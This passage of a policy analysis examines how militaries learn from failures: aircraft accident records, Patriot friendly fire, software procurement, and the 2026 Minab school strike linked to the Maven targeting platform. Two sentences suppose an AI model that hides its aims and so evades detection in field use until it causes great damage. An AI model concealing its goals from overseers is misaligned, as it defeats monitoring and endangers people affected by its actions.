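Officials who want faster fielding can point to harm from past delays. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested more than 1,000 vehicles designed to withstand roadside bombs, but the Marine Corps did not start buying them in large numbers until 2007. Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marines, concluded in 2008 that the delay had led to hundreds of avoidable deaths and injuries.

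The case is weaker as an argument against testing. The main obstacles were budget priorities and doubts about the need for the vehicles. Once Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made them a priority, the department tested them while it was buying them. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan later found that the new vehicles had saved no more lives than cheaper ones with medium armour, so better evidence might also have led to a better purchase. A 2011 Pentagon review of 67 delayed weapons programmes found that testing seldom caused the delay and more often revealed problems that took time to fix. The testing office helped to write the review and had an interest in that conclusion, but skipping the tests would not have removed the problems.

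Some delays in using AI are administrative. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to email. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but removing such obstacles for office work would save a lot of time at modest risk, and the attempt to do so is a merit of the strategy.

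Hegseth also argues that the department will learn faster by giving AI to operators and collecting their comments within days. This is clearly true for common faults. If a fault appears once in every 2,000 uses, a test team that runs 50 trials a day will need 40 days, on average, to see it. If 10,000 people each use the model twice a day, the fault will appear about ten times on the first day.

The harm those ten failures do depends on the task. If the model misstates a date in a draft memo, ten people correct it and the supplier learns from the error. But the department may not discover that the model has put a hospital on a list of military targets until people have been killed. Using a model in the field is also a poor way to discover that it hides its aims, because its users would see nothing wrong. For these reasons, learning through use should improve reliability in everyday tasks much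 more than it improves safety in war.

Even with ordinary faults, someone has to notice and report them. Three of the ten respondents in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. In a separate study of AI purchasing, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from their contracts, such as which testing requirements had worked. Requiring every unit to report AI failures to a shared database would cost little and would not delay any models.

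## Accident and combat records

The armed forces already keep shared records of aircraft failures. Those records are the best evidence that accidents can lead a military to pay for safety.

### The long fall in aircraft accidents

In 1947, the year it became a separate service, the US Air Force had about 44 serious accidents for every 100,000 hours flown. At that rate, a pilot who flew 5,000 hours in a career could expect about two. At the 2006 rate, only about one such pilot in 22 would have had a serious accident.

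| Year | Serious Air Force accidents per 100,000 flying hours |
|---|---|
| 1947 | about 44 |
| 1960 | about 6 |
| 1970 | about 3 |
| 1980 | about 2.5 |
| 1990 | about 1.5 |
| 2000 | about 1 |
| 2006 | 0.90 |
| 2014 | 0.44 (preliminary) |

The Air Force now calls these Class A mishaps. In 2006 it defined them as noncombat accidents that caused a death, a permanent total disability or at least $1 million of damage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Zero Mishaps*. The definition has changed, so the early and late figures are only roughly comparable.

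Luck also affects single years. The rate of 0.80 in fiscal 2009 came from 17 accidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about four. But luck cannot explain a fall that lasted decades and included the other services. Mehuron (1998), in *The Chart Page*, counted 309 serious accidents across the American armed forces in 1975 and 68 in 1997.

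Protected testimony is one practice that safety officers credit. The Air Force usually investigates a serious crash twice. A safety board looks for the cause and can promise witnesses confidentiality, so a pilot can admit a mistake without supplying evidence for punishment. A separate legal investigation gathers evidence for courts and the public. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the confidential statements from outsiders.

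GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* (1996) noted that earlier studies had questioned the independence of military accident investigators because many had ties to the command that suffered the accident. Until shortly before that audit, only the Army required investigation boards to include a voting investigator from its safety centre.

StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009) reports that the Air Force has attributed its improvement to more training and stricter adherence to procedures. The commentary also credits better engineering and maintenance. The B-52 had fewer than 1.5 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while the newer B-1 had 3.48. The B-52 is a simpler aircraft, and engineers have had decades to find and correct its faults.

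The Air Force has also paid for automation whose only purpose is safety. Pilots of fast jets sometimes lose consciousness in a tight turn or fail to notice that they are diving. Starting in the 1980s, Air Force researchers worked with NASA and Lockheed on a system that predicts when an F-16 is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot does not react, pulls it up. It entered regular service in 2014 and has since saved more than ten pilots. Development took about three decades, partly because pilots would not accept a system that took the controls when they were in no danger.

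Accidents were only one reason for the improvement. More reliable engines also helped, both in military aircraft and in airliners, which became much safer over the same period. Still, the services had a strong motive to learn from serious accidents, which according to GAO cost them between $1.2 billion and $1.6 billion a year in the early 1990s, even after the rate had fallen. The gains are not permanent. According to Pentagon figures given to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the rate across the services was 55 percent higher in 2024 than in 2020.

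### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot air defence system can identify and fire at targets largely by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, but nobody died.

The US Army Research Laboratory put the Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18 percent of engagements, while other accounts give 25 percent. The difference seems to come from whether they count the F-16 incident. The batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of 11 engagements were mistakes, or three of 12 with the F-16 included.

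The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles but had three concerns. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board said it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot batteries also received little information from other radars. Finally, the Army had designed the Patriot to operate mostly automatically and trained its crews to trust the software, because a heavy missile attack would require fast responses.

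In the Iraq war, by contrast, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the month when the nine missiles arrived. With some 60 batteries in the region, there were up to 2.5 million possible encounters between a battery and a friendly flight. If the batteries wrongly fired in only one encounter in a million, they would still have attacked two or three friendly aircraft. A Patriot could therefore be highly reliable against missiles and identify almost every aircraft correctly, yet still endanger friendly ones.

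The Army also admitted, in a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on missiles had weakened the crews' ability to keep track of other aircraft. It responded with new software, displays and procedures. Remedies that involved several services took longer. In 2004 the Pentagon was already developing a better identification system, but its target for full use was 2020. The board expected Patriot batteries to switch by about 2015 to MEADS, a system with better links to other radars, but in 2011 the United States decided not to buy it.

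### Decisions made years before an accident

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces such failures to the way armed forces buy software. His paper *Machine Failing* (2024) compares three accidents with one success.

| Case | Outcome | Problem with the software | Earlier warning or later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser USS Vincennes, 1988 | Shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 | The display did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending | An engineer had asked for such a display in the 1970s |
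| Patriot, 2003 | Three aircrew killed | Poor identification of aircraft | Exercises and trials had exposed the problem |
| Destroyer USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Hit an oil tanker, killing ten sailors | Confusing touch-screen steering | Crews regularly disabled the touch screen |
| Kabul airlift, 2021 | More than 120,000 people flown out | Flight-planning software overloaded | Developers repaired it within 12 hours, with users' help |

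The military bought the software involved in the three accidents by the waterfall method, in which officials settle the requirements before a contractor designs, builds and tests the system. Operators see it near the end, when changes are expensive. Matt Jaffe, the engineer at the contractor RCA who asked for the altitude display, recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for one meeting of a few hours. The developers of the Kabul software instead released small changes and tried them with users.

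Ding also describes a 1991 Patriot failure in which an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A tiny rounding error in the Patriot's clock grew as long as the computer ran. After 100 hours, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

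Official inquiries tend to miss these earlier decisions. The Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. According to Ding, this is because military operators usually staff the inquiries and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and ordered physical throttles, but held nobody accountable for the development of the steering software.

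The Vincennes disaster led the Navy to start a research programme on how crews make decisions under stress, including work on training and better displays. So the deaths of foreign civilians can prompt a military to pay for safety work, at least when those deaths are widely publicised.

Ding's evidence supports a plausible mechanism but does not show how strong it is. All the cases are American, and Ding chose well-known accidents instead of counting how often waterfall projects worked safely. The Kabul software planned flights for a single operation and controlled no weapons. If Ding is right, the January strategy's demand for quick feedback from operators should make military AI safer. But Ding warns that officials usually promote such methods for efficiency. User feedback also leaves out the people being bombed, because they never test the software.

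### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven, the Palantir platform that American forces used in Iran, combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should attack a target and with which weapons, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

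On that first day, February 28, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. The building had once been inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 a wall separated the school from the base, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

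The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the database used for targeting. Some parts of the story are much better supported than others.

| Statement | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A strike on February 28 destroyed the school and killed more than 100 children | Established, though the exact toll is disputed |
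| American forces used Maven in the opening strikes | Established: officials have described its use publicly |
| An American missile hit the school | Strongly supported by physical evidence and unnamed officials; the administration has not formally accepted blame |
| Old intelligence listed the building as military | Reported by several outlets, citing officials |
| Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target | Unknown |
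| Too much reliance on AI contributed | Alleged, citing an unpublished Pentagon review |

Accounts of AI's role in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common human error was probably to blame. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators blamed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats those four causes, though its title mentions only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

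These accounts may be compatible. If the database listed the target as a naval building, a planning system could process it as designed, and much faster than a human team. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this error. AI might also have prevented the error. Semafor notes that software can compare old and new satellite images for changes, although it is unclear whether anyone asked for that check.

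As of November 26, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Central Command received them in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, and officials then said they needed to examine the causes further. In October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon leaders meant to withhold the report until after the November 3 elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

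Brian Hudson pointed out in an opinion article that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March, while the investigation was under way. Officials may have had good reasons to keep a system their forces relied on in a war, but a supplier could reasonably conclude that a disaster of this kind does not threaten its sales.

### Four conditions for learning

Aircraft accidents led to lasting improvements partly because people could see the failure, investigators could trace its cause, most of the dead belonged to the service itself, and the findings reached those who could act on them. These conditions also held for the missile explosions of the 1960s, which led the Air Force to require system safety.

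| Case | Visible | Cause traced | Own people harmed | Findings shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force crashes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, apart from protected testimony |
| Patriot, 2003 | Yes | Mostly | Yes, and allies | Summary public, full report secret |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Yes | Partly: the inquiry neglected design | No | Yes |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minab, 2026 | Yes | In dispute | No | No |
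| Most AI targeting errors | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

The Minab strike drew attention because the victims were children and reporters could study satellite images. A strike on the wrong warehouse may never be noticed. If the pilot hits the building the system recommended, the mission looks like a success unless somebody later checks who was inside.

Tracing the cause can be difficult even after the military admits a mistake. American aircraft killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024. A senior military technologist had said that algorithms helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. When reporters asked about al-Rawi's death, a military spokesperson first said there was no sign that anyone had used AI, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was AI-assisted. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in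 an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) adds that none of the hundreds of American civilian-harm reviews Airwars had read examined the targeting technology.

This problem looks fixable. Airwars reports that the agency that analyses satellite images for the Pentagon already puts a standard label on intelligence produced with AI. The military could keep that label attached to a target until the strike, and record which model proposed the target and how long a person spent checking it. The checking time matters because Maven can reportedly handle 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

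How long the response to deaths lasts depends partly on who died. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places Minab alongside a 2015 strike on an Afghan hospital, which killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians. After the Kabul strike and press investigations of others, the Pentagon adopted a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and set up a centre to carry it out. In 2025, it cut that work back sharply. Pilots and their families push for aircraft safety whoever is defence secretary, but foreign civilians have no comparable influence in Washington.

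Secrecy makes it harder to learn from these failures. If an AI company cannot find out how its model behaved in a strike, it cannot correct the model, and other companies cannot avoid the same mistake. Some secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew what confuses a targeting system could exploit it. But the Air Force keeps accident testimony confidential while circulating the lessons, and the Defense Science Board published its main findings on the Patriot missile system although the full report was secret.

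Military AI therefore comes closest to meeting these conditions when it harms its own side, as when a drone crashes on take-off or attacks friendly troops. Targeting errors that kill foreigners usually meet few of the conditions, and a model that hides its aims may not fail visibly until it does great damage.

Rare disasters are harder to learn from even when all four conditions hold. In 1975 the American services had 309 serious aircraft accidents, so a reform that prevented a fifth of them would have had a visible effect within a year or so. By contrast, an AI system that causes one catastrophe every five years on average has a 5 percent chance of going 15 years without one. If engineers fixed the system completely, the military would therefore have to wait about 15 years to be 95 percent confident that the fix had worked, and by then it would have replaced the system many times.

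Exercises can provide some of the failure data missing from accident and combat records. Testers could add schools and clinics to old target lists and count how many the software and its operators catch. They would get hundreds of results in a week without hurting anyone, and could use the scores to compare suppliers. But a commander has to ask for such a test. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.
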